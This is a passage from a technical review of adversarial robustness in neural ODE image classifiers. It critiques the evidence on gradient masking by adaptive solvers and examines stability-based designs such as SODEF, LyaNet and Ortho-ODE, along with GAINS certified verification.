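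Yan and colleagues also combined TisODE with random resizing and padding, and reported 66.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a perturbation size of 0.3. This result is hard to trust because Athalye and colleagues had already broken the resizing defence.

### Looser solving, fewer successful attacks

Also in 2019, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, tested neural ODEs with an adaptive solver. They compared an ordinary residual network, a mixed network with some residual layers and an ODE block, and a network that consisted almost entirely of one ODE block. They trained the last two with a tolerance of 0.001, then changed the tolerance and attacked them with at most ten steps of PGD. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for two L-infinity budgets. (The larger one, 0.03, is close to the usual 8/255.)

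| Network | Tolerance | Error on clean images | Attack success, budget 0.01 | Attack success, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | none | 7.3% | 81% | 100% |
| Mixed | 0.0001 | 7.8% | 79% | 100% |
| Mixed | 1 | 7.9% | 62% | 100% |
| ODE only | 0.0001 | 9.1% | 73% | 100% |
| ODE only | 1 | 11.3% | 28% | 81% |

With an accurate solver, the mixed network was hardly more robust than the residual one. The ODE-only network did somewhat better, but it had 1.2 million weights against the residual network's 7.9 million, so the difference may be unrelated to its use of differential equations. Loosening the solver's tolerance had the largest effect, cutting the attack's success rate on the ODE-only network from 73% to 28% while raising the network's error on clean images by about two percentage points.

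Carrara and colleagues suggested that solving the ODE less precisely blurs the decision boundaries and so weakens the perturbation. As evidence, they found that the internal states of a clean picture and its perturbed version were closer together at higher solver tolerances. But a weak attack would also leave the two states close together. At a tolerance of 1, the solver accepts very large errors, which can make the gradient inaccurate if the attack uses the adjoint method. Ten PGD steps aren't enough to rule out a weak attack, and Carrara and colleagues left the Carlini and Wagner attack for later work.

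The follow-up paper *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization* (Carrara, Falchi and Amato, 2021) found that robustness rises when the solver tolerance at test time differs from the one used in training, and proposed detecting adversarial examples by varying the tolerance at random. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) notes that the attacker in such work typically uses the training tolerance. If so, the attacker crafts the perturbation on one version of the network and the defender uses another, so the experiment partly tests whether attacks transfer between versions. A real white-box attacker would use the defender's tolerance, or average over several.

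### Scores too good to be true

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020) reported in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* that their neural ODE, which used an adaptive solver and no adversarial training, kept 59.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. A residual network trained with TRADES kept 44.50% in the same test. The neural ODE classified only 69.94% of clean images correctly, so the attack apparently fooled it on only about 16% of the images it had classified correctly.

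The MNIST results show that the attacks missed perturbations that would have fooled the model. Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was about 97.5% at every budget from 0.2 to 0.5, and under 40 steps of PGD it was still 75.23% at a budget of 0.5. But pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square without computing a gradient. Any classifier would then be right at most about 11% of the time, the share of the most common digit.

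This is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Another appeared on CIFAR-10, where the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, succeeded with 1,000 queries, although it had almost no effect on MNIST. Chu and colleagues acknowledged the failure but still concluded that neural ODEs are naturally robust.

Their theory doesn't support the conclusion either. Their proof uses the inequality (1 + hK)ⁿ ≤ e^(nhK), where h is the step length, K the Lipschitz constant and n the number of steps. This inequality still holds when h is 1, as in a residual network, yet they argued that a residual network loses an upper bound on how far errors can grow because of that step length.

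### SONet and SOBlock

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, tried to build stability into the equation itself. Their block has two states, x and z, which drive each other:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

Here σ is an activation function, W is a weight matrix, and γ is a small damping factor. The block's input sets the initial x, and its output is the final z. Both equations use the same weights, but with the opposite sign in the second.

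The reason for the sign is easiest to see without σ and γ. If s is the vector of all the entries of x and z, the two equations become ds/dt = As, where A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). The squared length of s changes at the rate 2sᵀAs. This rate is zero because sᵀAs is a single number and so equals its own transpose, which gives sᵀAs = sᵀAᵀs = −sᵀAs. The length of s therefore never changes. The difference between two solutions obeys the same equation, so a perturbation also keeps its length.

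For example, if x and z are single numbers and W is 2, the point (x, z) moves in a circle around the origin. A gap of 0.1 between two such points is still 0.1 at time 1, whereas dz/dt = 2z would stretch it to 0.74.

Huang and colleagues prove that the full equations are stable in the sense of Lyapunov, meaning that a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the equations run. The theorem requires a positive γ and an activation function whose slope is always positive, but the experiments set γ to 0. It also doesn't specify how small the input change must be, so it doesn't guarantee robustness at a budget of 8/255.

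They built two kinds of network from a ten-layer residual network. SONet uses the stable block throughout, and SOBlock uses it only in place of the first layer. Both used an adaptive solver with a tolerance of 0.1 and were trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table compares them with the same residual network trained with TRADES at 1/λ = 6. The number of channels is the network's width, and the L-infinity budget is 0.031.

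| Network | Channels | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini and Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 32 | 88.1% | 53.7% | 19.6% | 0% | 2.5% |
| SOBlock | 32 | 90.3% | 58.2% | 52.0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| TRADES | 32 | 73.7% | 43.5% | 43.3% | 38.9% | 63.6% |
| SONet | 64 | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| SOBlock | 64 | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| TRADES | 64 | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

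A 20-step PGD evaluation alone would have made the wider SOBlock look like a breakthrough. It was 17 points more accurate than TRADES under that attack and 15 points more accurate on clean images. After 1,000 steps, its lead under attack was still 11 points.

The order reverses in the last two columns. SOBlock fell to 0% under the Carlini and Wagner attack, and to 7.6% and 11.7% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from scores. SPSA was a weak attack here, with 20 steps and 32 samples, and the TRADES networks did much better against it than against PGD. This is strong evidence of gradient masking, because SPSA easily beat SOBlock without using the model's gradients, while 1,000 steps with gradients could not.

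An earlier hint came from SONet, whose score fell by more than half when the attack went from 20 to 1,000 steps, while the TRADES scores hardly changed. Extra steps should make little difference once an attack has found the worst perturbations.

### Only the adaptive solvers looked robust

To find the source of the masking, Huang and colleagues put SOBlock into a larger residual network and trained it with different solvers. They did the same with an ordinary neural ODE. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Euler's method, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (which combines four evaluations of f per step), and the adaptive Dormand–Prince method.

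| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, step 1 | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | Runge–Kutta, step 1 | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | Adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 94.2% | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| SOBlock | Adaptive, tolerance 0.001 | 94.3% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Neural ODE | Euler, step 1 | 87.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural ODE | Runge–Kutta, step 1 | 87.8% | 0% | 0% |
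| Neural ODE | Adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 87.4% | 42.7% | 13.1% |
| Neural ODE | Adaptive, tolerance 0.001 | 87.5% | 36.2% | 7.8% |

SOBlock also scored between 58% and 67% at 20 steps with two other adaptive solvers. So the apparent robustness occurred with adaptive solvers, whether or not the equation was stable.

Solver error, rather than masking, might explain why the stable design failed with Euler's method. In the circular example, one Euler step of length 1 multiplies the gap between two solutions by √(1 + 2²), or about 2.24, instead of preserving it. But solver error explains the Runge–Kutta network's score of 0% less well, because a Runge–Kutta step of the same length shrinks the gap to about 0.75 of its size in this example, though this method also becomes unstable with larger weights. Solver error also can't explain why the Carlini and Wagner attack and SPSA worked on networks that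 used an adaptive solver.

### How step lengths that depend on the input disturb the gradient

The Dormand–Prince solver computes two versions of each step, a fourth-order one and a fifth-order one, and treats the difference as the error. Let err be this error divided by the permitted error. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Either way, it sets the next step length to roughly

h_new = 0.9 · h · (1/err)^(1/5)

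The 0.9 is a safety margin, and the solver never shortens a step to less than a fifth of its length or lengthens it more than tenfold. If err is 0.5, the next step is about 3% longer than the last, but if a perturbation raises err to 0.6, the next step is 0.3% shorter. The pixels therefore affect the output both through f and through the places where the solver evaluates f. The adjoint method accounts only for the effect through f, and so does backpropagation if the software treats the step lengths as constants.

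The effect is largest where the solver changes its number of steps. In the earlier example of dx/dt = −0.5x, the crude solver compares one full step with two half steps. For a step of length 1, the two results differ by 0.0625x, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the solver accepts the full step if x is at most 0.16. From x = 0.159, it takes one step and returns 0.0795. From x = 0.161, it rejects that step, takes two of length 0.5 and returns 0.0906. The output rises by 0.0111, but an attacker following the gradient, which is 0.5 just below the threshold, would expect a rise of only 0.001.

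Huang and colleagues recorded where an ordinary neural ODE's solver stopped between times 0 and 1 during a PGD attack. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver made one stop, which moved from 0.262 after the first attack iteration to 0.244 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, its two initial stops moved from 0.097 and 0.423 to 0.094 and 0.409, and it added a third at 0.981. They concluded that a looser tolerance moves the stops more and so masks the gradient more.

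This explanation is probably incomplete. If loose solving were the only cause, a hundredfold tighter tolerance should have removed most of the masking, but SOBlock still scored 63.9%. The Carlini and Wagner attack also uses gradients that pass through the adaptive solver, and it succeeds on every image, so those gradients contain enough information to fool the network.

The two attacks also use different losses. PGD used cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident, as it did with defensive distillation. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses the raw scores instead. Huang and colleagues trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which can let raw scores grow large. But PGD with cross-entropy broke every fixed-step network, so overconfidence can't be the whole cause unless the adaptive solvers made it worse. Overconfidence and solver error could plausibly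 combine, with a confident network producing only a small gradient that the solver's errors then distort. Running PGD with a loss on the raw scores, and then with the step lengths held fixed, would help separate them.

### What masking by the solver can't explain

None of this accounts for Yan and colleagues' results. Their solver took the same ten steps for every image, and they backpropagated through those steps, so the gradient was exact. Their neural ODEs also did better on random noise, which doesn't depend on gradients. Huang and colleagues' fixed-step result doesn't settle the question, because a neural ODE that takes a single Euler step of length 1 is a residual block.

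Weak attacks explain part of the neural ODE's advantage. The main experiments used only noise and the fast gradient sign method to compare networks trained on clean data, and the advantage shrinks under PGD. For the SVHN networks trained with noise, it was 24 points under the fast gradient sign method at 5/255 and 13 points under PGD with the same budget. The paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps, and a stronger attack might have reduced the advantage further. But both kinds of network faced the same attacks, so weak attacks alone don't explain why the neural ODE did better.

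The amount of computation is a better candidate explanation. These were small networks, and the neural ODE applied its middle layers ten times while the convolutional network applied its own once. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues made a fairer comparison on MNIST. They repeated the residual block 20 times with shared weights and gave the neural ODE 20 Euler steps of 0.05. Under the fast gradient sign method at 0.3, the convolutional network's score rose from 24.0% to 49.7%, and the neural ODE scored 53.4%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to less than 4. Under PGD at 0.2, the convolutional network scored 4.8% and the neural ODE 11.8%, so both misclassified most images.

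Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from running the same layers many times. A repeated residual block is itself Euler's method with a step of 1, so it could also be considered a neural ODE. Even then, the benefit doesn't require the small steps or smooth path that were the point of the continuous design.

The effect of weight decay is harder to judge. Yan and colleagues used the same setting, 0.0005, for both kinds of network, and Huang and colleagues used none. Smaller weights generally make a function less steep, so this could help explain why Yan and colleagues found some robustness with fixed steps and Huang and colleagues found none. But the two groups also used different data, step lengths and attacks. And in Yan and colleagues' MNIST and SVHN networks, a normalisation step rescales the output of every convolution, which cancels much of the direct effect of shrinking its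 weights. None of these papers compares the same neural ODE trained with and without weight decay.

The choice of fixed-step solver can also affect robustness. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports that robust accuracy on MNIST varies with the step size, and even between fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods that differ only in their coefficients.

In 2021, Kang and colleagues retested both of Yan and colleagues' designs, this time without noise in the training images. On MNIST, under 20 PGD steps of 0.1 with a budget of 0.3, the plain neural ODE scored 0.29% and TisODE 0.4%. These scores show how little the architecture contributes by itself. They are consistent with the earlier figure of 13.0%, which came from networks trained with noise. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, a network scored 2.39% without an ODE block, 3.36% with a neural ODE and 6.82% with TisODE.

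Adaptive solvers can evidently mask gradients, but the MNIST result indicates that they don't always do so. Kang and colleagues used a fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver, apparently an adaptive one, and plain PGD still broke the network almost completely. Chu and colleagues had reported 90.55% accuracy at the same perturbation budget with an adaptive solver of the same order. They had run their equation until time 100 on MNIST, instead of the usual 1, which may have degraded the gradient more.

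Later papers still treat the early results as sound. In *Ortho-ODE*, Purohit (2023) tried to explain the "natural robustness" of neural ODEs. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* cites the 2019 work on tolerance as showing that neural ODEs are inherently more robust than residual networks.

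## From 2021: neural ODEs designed or certified to be stable

The solution curves of a neural ODE can spread apart even though they never cross, so a robust model needs a limit on how far they spread. From 2021, several groups trained networks whose equations pull neighbouring solutions together. Others tried to prove that no perturbation up to a given size could change the output. Much of this work relies on bounds on how fast a perturbation can grow.

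### Two bounds on a growing perturbation

Let z₁(t) be the path that starts from the clean input to the ODE block, z₂(t) the path that starts from the perturbed one, and δ(t) the gap between them. The gap changes at the rate f(z₂) − f(z₁). If f has the Lipschitz constant L, the length of this rate is at most L‖δ‖, so the gap grows no faster than a debt with continuously compounded interest at rate L:

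‖δ(T)‖ ≤ e^(LT) · ‖δ(0)‖

This is Grönwall's inequality, which assumes the worst case, in which the whole rate of change pushes the two solutions directly apart. For dx/dt = −0.5x, L is 0.5, so the inequality allows a gap to grow 1.65-fold by time 1, but the gap actually shrinks to 0.607 of its original size.

A sharper bound counts only the part of the rate that points along the gap. The squared length of the gap changes according to

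½ · d/dt ‖δ‖² = δ · (f(z₂) − f(z₁))

If the right-hand side never exceeds μ‖δ‖², then ‖δ(T)‖ ≤ e^(μT) · ‖δ(0)‖. Unlike L, μ can be negative, in which case every gap shrinks.

For a linear equation dz/dt = Az, the right-hand side is δᵀAδ. A is the sum of a symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part. The skew-symmetric part contributes nothing to δᵀAδ, which is also why SONet's equations, in their simplest form, keep every gap constant. The smallest valid μ is therefore the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, which is called the logarithmic norm of A. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, use this norm to decide whether a neural ODE can amplify a perturbation. For a nonlinear f, the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state) replaces A, and μ is the largest logarithmic norm over all states. For dx/dt = −0.5x,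 μ is −0.5 and the bound gives exactly 0.607.

### Why negative eigenvalues are not enough

Many stability arguments rely on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. For a linear equation, if they all have negative real parts, every perturbation eventually dies out. But a neural ODE stops at a finite time, often T = 1, and the perturbation may still be growing then.

Take the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), which gives the equations

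du/dt = −u + 4v

dv/dt = −v

Both eigenvalues are −1. If an attacker raises v by 1 and leaves u unchanged, the change in v decays as e^(−t), but it also changes u by 4te^(−t). At time 1, v has changed by 0.37 and u by 1.47, so the perturbation has grown from length 1 to 1.52. A perturbation of length 1 in the worst direction, about (0.23, 0.97), grows to 1.56.

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, measure such growth by the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

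λ = (1/T) · ln(largest factor by which a tiny perturbation grows by time T)

In the example, λ is ln(1.56), or 0.44, so perturbations can grow even though both of the matrix's eigenvalues are negative. The symmetric part of the matrix has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1), with eigenvalues 1 and −3. The logarithmic norm is therefore 1, which gives a bound of e, or 2.72, on the growth factor. The Lipschitz constant is 4.24, so Grönwall's inequality gives a bound of 69.

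| Time | Largest actual growth | Exponent λ | Logarithmic-norm bound | Grönwall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 2.72 | 69 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 7.39 | about 4,800 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.40 | 148 | about 1.6 billion |

Some perturbations remain larger than their original size until about time 2.2. The eigenvalues correctly describe long-term behavior, while the logarithmic norm is accurate at first but then greatly overestimates growth. A network that stops at time 1 does so just after growth peaks at a factor of 1.57.

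Guglielmi and colleagues point out that if the equation changes over time, negative eigenvalues don't guarantee that perturbations eventually shrink. Suppose the weights alternate between the matrix above and its transpose, switching after every unit of time. Both eigenvalues are −1 at every moment, but a perturbation in the worst direction grows 2.43-fold every two units, and 84-fold by time 10.

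### A resting point for each class

Kang and colleagues designed their network, SODEF, around stable equilibria. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a solution that starts there stays there. They call an equilibrium stable if solutions that start close enough to it converge to it. If the features of a clean cat picture lie near a stable equilibrium, the features of a slightly perturbed copy should converge to the same point.

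Training adds three requirements, each on average over the features that enter the block:

- f is close to zero there, so the features start near an equilibrium.
- Every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is negative.
- In every row, the diagonal entry is larger in size than all the other entries combined.

By a theorem of linear algebra, a matrix with the last two properties has only eigenvalues with negative real parts. Kang and colleagues use these properties because computing the eigenvalues of a large Jacobian takes too long. The row condition is stronger than requiring the eigenvalues to have negative real parts. Where it holds, the largest entry of a small perturbation shrinks from the start, because its decay outweighs everything the other entries can add to it. The matrix in the example fails the condition because 4 is larger than 1.

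However, training constrains only an average over the images. If a diagonal entry is −3 for half of the images and +1 for the other half, its average of −1 satisfies the constraint, although half of the images start at unstable points. The theory also guarantees only that sufficiently small perturbations vanish as time goes to infinity, and it gives no bound on how small they must be.

Giving each class a stable equilibrium also leaves a boundary between the classes. The equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, with the boundary at 0. By time 5, solutions that start at 0.9 and 0.8 are less than 0.00001 apart, but those that start at 0.05 and −0.05 have moved to 0.99 and −0.99. An attacker who can push the features across the boundary can still change the predicted class, and the convolutional layers before the ODE block may amplify a small change to the image enough to push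 them across.

To keep the equilibria apart, Kang and colleagues fixed the final layer so that the class directions are as far from one another as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two directions is −1/9. They tested this layer separately. On MNIST, under PGD with a budget of 0.3, it raised TisODE's accuracy from 0.4% to 20.2% but left the plain neural ODE's at about 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, it raised the plain neural ODE's accuracy from 7.8% to 14.7%.

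The SODEF paper reports much larger gains for the complete design under PGD, up to 44.02 percentage points over TisODE on MNIST, 52.54 on CIFAR-10 and 18.91 on CIFAR-100. TisODE's accuracy can't be below zero, so SODEF must have classified at least 52.54% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly in the test with the largest gain. TRADES reached 56.61% at a budget of 0.031. If SODEF's budget was 0.1, as in the tests of the final layer, it did better than adversarial training is ever likely to do at that budget.

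Gradient masking is a plausible explanation, because a block that shrinks perturbations also shrinks gradients. In the example with equilibria at 1 and −1, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is about 0.00006 at an input of 0.9, and the errors of an adaptive solver could easily be larger than that. An attacker could test this explanation with BPDA, replacing the ODE block with the identity function in the backward pass.

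*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* lists SODEF and a 2022 design by Li and colleagues as having stable, well-separated equilibria. It also tests SODEF's final layer in its own network. Under fast gradient sign method attacks, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 was 15.5% with the layer and 14.3% without it. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.006, accuracy was 30.4% with the layer and 32.1% without it. The final layer alone therefore does little, at least in that network, but the experiment doesn't test the stability conditions.

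### Making the loss fall along the path

An equation can also be stable around the wrong answer. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, therefore built the correct label into the definition of stability. Let V be the loss the network would have if the solver stopped at the current state. They require V to fall at a rate at least proportional to its size:

dV/dt ≤ −κV

It follows that V(t) ≤ V(0) · e^(−κt). With κ = 5, an image whose correct class starts with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 at time 0 and at most 0.016 at time 1, which is a probability of more than 98%. (In control theory, a quantity that has to fall in this way is a Lyapunov function.)

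By the chain rule, dV/dt is the gradient of V with respect to the state, multiplied by f. A program can therefore check the condition at a single state without solving the equation. The training loss is the size of the violation, max(0, dV/dt + κV). If V is 2, dV/dt is −3 and κ is 5, the violation is −3 + 10 = 7. One version of the training method adds up the violations at randomly sampled states and times, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the solver.

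If the average violation reaches zero, the loss falls exponentially for every training example. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues derive a robustness guarantee from this, but they also need a Lipschitz constant to limit the effect of a perturbation. In their network, f takes the picture as an extra input throughout, so a perturbation changes the equation as well as the starting point, and the perturbed picture might converge just as quickly to the wrong class. They leave open what happens when training only roughly satisfies the condition, and whether it carries over to new images. In their experiments, LyaNet matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of ordinary neural ODEs and could be more robust to attack.

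### Contraction everywhere, and how a final layer can undo it

The strictest requirement is contractivity, which means that all solutions approach one another exponentially, wherever they start. In *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022) design neural ODEs that meet this requirement. They take Hamiltonian equations, which describe frictionless systems such as an ideal pendulum, and make them contractive by tuning a single number.

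The earlier linear equations dz/dt = 2x and dx/dt = −2z move every point in a circle and keep every gap constant. Subtracting γz from the first and γx from the second gives a logarithmic norm of −γ, and this number alone determines how fast gaps shrink. With γ = 1, a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.037 by time 1. The gradient shrinks by the same factor as it passes back through the block, so it can't explode during training.

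Zakwan and colleagues demonstrated the robustness of their networks on MNIST with noisy test images, which is weak evidence about attacks.

A more basic problem is that contraction shrinks the gap between images of a cat and a dog as well as the gap between a cat image and its perturbed copy. The equation dz/dt = −z shrinks every gap by a factor of e (about 2.72) by time 1. If training increases the final layer's weights by the same factor, the network gives exactly the same scores as it would without the ODE block. Robustness therefore depends on how much a perturbation grows relative to the distance between the classes.

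Purohit instead relied on Grönwall's inequality and limited the Lipschitz constant of f. In this design, Ortho-ODE, the layers of f are orthogonal convolutions, which never lengthen a vector. Even if f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, though, perturbations can grow 2.72-fold per unit of time. On MNIST under PGD at 0.3, Ortho-ODE scored 11.56%, compared with 13.02% for a plain neural ODE, and on CIFAR-10 it scored 11.4%, compared with 12.56%. The results are hard to trust because, on MNIST, the residual network scored 16.07% under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 but 32.67% under PGD at 0.2, a stronger attack with a budget more than six times as large.

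### Changing the weights as little as possible

The 2025 method of minimal weight changes uses the logarithmic norm directly and prevents the final layer from undoing the effect. It applies to blocks of the form dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), where the slope of the activation function σ lies between 0.1 and 1. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of the current slopes.

The logarithmic norm of A alone is not enough, because D can make matters worse. The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−3, −1) has a logarithmic norm of −1. If the slope of the second unit drops to 0.1, the second row becomes (−0.3, −0.1) and the logarithmic norm rises to 0.87. The bound on growth over one unit of time goes from 0.37 to 2.39. The method therefore controls the largest logarithmic norm over all permitted D:

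1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Find the smallest change to A that brings the largest logarithmic norm down to a chosen target. An inner loop looks for the best direction of change at a given size, and an outer loop adjusts the size.
3. Freeze the new A and retrain the other layers. The final layer must have norm 1, and the layers before the block must keep the norms they had after step 1.

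The target is usually slightly above zero, because forcing the block to contract can reduce accuracy. Together, the target and the fixed norms cap the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

On MNIST, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 14.3% to 61.9% at a budget of 0.1, and clean accuracy stayed at about 98%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 32.1% to 47.3% at a budget of 0.006, which is less than a fifth of the usual 8/255. The paper reports only single-step attacks, in the L-infinity and L2 norms, and PGD would probably lower these scores. The researchers also chose the best target separately for each attack strength, but a real defender would not know the attack strength in advance.

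A stable block alone does not guarantee a robust network. In one of the paper's comparisons, the block follows the equation dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), for which the distance between two solutions never grows, whatever the weights. The network still misclassified 44% of MNIST digits under the single-step attack of size 0.1, and its clean accuracy was only 90.2%. The layer in front of the block can enlarge a perturbation before the block acts on it.

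### Suppressing large exponents

Kuehn and Wöhrer penalised the growth of perturbations along the paths the data take. They trained two small neural ODEs to separate two crescent-shaped sets of points in a plane, using Euler steps of 0.1 up to time 10, and mapped the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent for a grid of starting points. The exponents were highest in a narrow ridge that closely followed the decision boundary. This makes sense because the network separates the classes by pushing points on either side apart.

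They then added the average exponent of the training points to the loss, counting only the part above 0.05. When the penalty covered the whole time interval, the decision boundary hardly changed. The solutions moved less, but the final layer offset this by placing its own boundaries closer together, which is the same scaling problem as before. When the penalty covered only the early part of the interval (up to time 2 in one network and time 6 in the other), the ridge faded and the band of uncertain predictions around the decision boundary widened.

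Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that this improves robustness, but they don't report accuracy under attack. A wider band reduces confident mistakes near the boundary without necessarily moving the boundary further from the data, so the smallest perturbation that changes a label could be as small as before. The penalty also needs a second backpropagation, which takes computation that grows with the square of the time it covers. Nobody has yet shown that the penalty works on images.

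The table compares the tests of all these designs. (A dash marks a detail that the table leaves out.)

| Design | Solver | Data and attack | Budget | Accuracy | Plain neural ODE | Test by another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, final layer only | Runge–Kutta, fifth order | CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.1 | 14.7% | 7.8% | 30.4% against 32.1% for a plain neural ODE (CIFAR-10, single step, 0.006) |
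| SODEF, complete | — | CIFAR-10, PGD | — | At least 52.5% | — | — |
| LyaNet | — | Image datasets | — | Higher than plain, by its own account | — | — |
| Contractive Hamiltonian | — | MNIST, noise | — | — | — | — |
| Ortho-ODE | — | MNIST, PGD | 0.3 | 11.6% | 13.0% | — |
| Minimal weight changes | — | MNIST, **single step only** | 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.3% | — |
| Minimal weight changes | — | CIFAR-10, **single step only** | 0.006 | 47.3% | 32.1% | — |
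| Exponent suppression | Euler, step 0.1 | Points in a plane, no attack | None | None | None | — |

The largest robustness gains were measured either with a single-step attack or with PGD on a design that may mask its gradients. These results need to be confirmed with both a test like AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on the ODE block.

### Why adaptive solvers defeat standard verification

A robustness certificate doesn't depend on how strong an attack was used to test the model. A common way to compute one is to replace the value of each input and unit with a range. If a pixel may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the program computes the resulting range for every unit in the next layer and continues layer by layer to the class scores. It then checks that the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case.

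With a fixed-step solver, a neural ODE is a long ordinary network, and standard certification methods apply. An adaptive solver has no fixed list of operations, because it chooses each step length from its estimated error. A range of inputs gives a range of errors, and so a continuous range of step lengths. After the first step, the solver could be at any of infinitely many times, each with its own range of states. Earlier work analysed only the equation, not the solver, and mostly in fewer than ten dimensions.

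### GAINS: steps on a grid

Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, changed the solver so that it could be verified. Their method, GAINS, allows only step lengths that differ by powers of a whole number such as 2. After each step, the solver divides the estimated error by the permitted error and follows a simple rule:

- If the result is above 1, reject the step and try half the length.
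- If it is at most 1/32, accept the step and double the next one.
- Otherwise, accept the step and keep the length.

The threshold of 1/32 applies to a fifth-order method, where doubling the step multiplies the error by roughly 2⁵, or 32. The first step has a fixed length, based on an average from training, so that it doesn't depend on the input. With the grid, the solver takes at most about twice as many steps as an unrestricted one.

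Even with only three possibilities after each step, ten steps can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. GAINS therefore merges sequences that reach the same time with the same step length. Suppose the solver starts at time 0 with a step of ½. If the range of possible errors includes 1, the step may be accepted for some inputs and rejected for others, so GAINS follows both cases. In the first, the solver reaches time ½ and keeps a step of ½. In the second, it goes back to time 0 with a step of ¼, and may reach time ½ after two steps and then double its step length. If it does, both cases are at time ½ with a step of ½, and GAINS can merge them. If the state lies between 0.55 and 0.61 in one case and between 0.57 and 0.63 in the other, GAINS continues with the single range from 0.55 to 0.63. With merging, the number of steps to analyse grows only a little faster than the square of the integration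 time.

Plain ranges quickly become too wide because they don't capture how quantities depend on one another. For dx/dt = −0.5x and a starting range of 0.9 to 1.1, one Euler step of length 1 gives 0.45 to 0.55. A program that adds the range of x to the range of −0.5x gets 0.35 to 0.65, because it combines the smallest x with the reduction for the largest x. GAINS also computes bounds that are linear functions of the input, which would give the exact range here.

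Merging is harder for linear bounds, because two sequences can give two different upper bounds u₁ and u₂ on the same state. Their maximum equals u₁ + max(0, u₂ − u₁). The second term is a rectified linear unit, which standard verifiers can already bound linearly.

### What GAINS can certify

Zeqiri and colleagues also trained networks to have tight bounds by minimising the worst loss that the ranges allow. They tested all networks on the first 1,000 test images and averaged three runs. The number after "GAINS" is the budget used in training.

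| Data and test budget | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | GAINS, 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Ordinary | 98.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Adversarial | 99.2% | 59.4% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | GAINS, 0.22 | 91.8% | 84.5% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 88.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
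| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 80.9% | 70.2% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | GAINS, 0.11 | 75.1% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the true robust accuracy of the GAINS network on these images is between 89.0% and 91.5%. For the adversarially trained network, it is between 0% and 95.4%. That network may well be the more robust of the two, but its bounds are too loose to prove it. The ordinary networks, trained without any protection against attacks, show almost no robustness.

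The method also works for forecasts. Zeqiri and colleagues predicted the last measurement in medical records without using data from the 24 hours before it. They counted a forecast as robust if a perturbation could raise its error by at most 10% plus 0.01. With ordinary training, no forecasts were certified at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Training with GAINS at the same budget raised the certified share to 68.0% and increased the average error only from 0.512 to 0.515.

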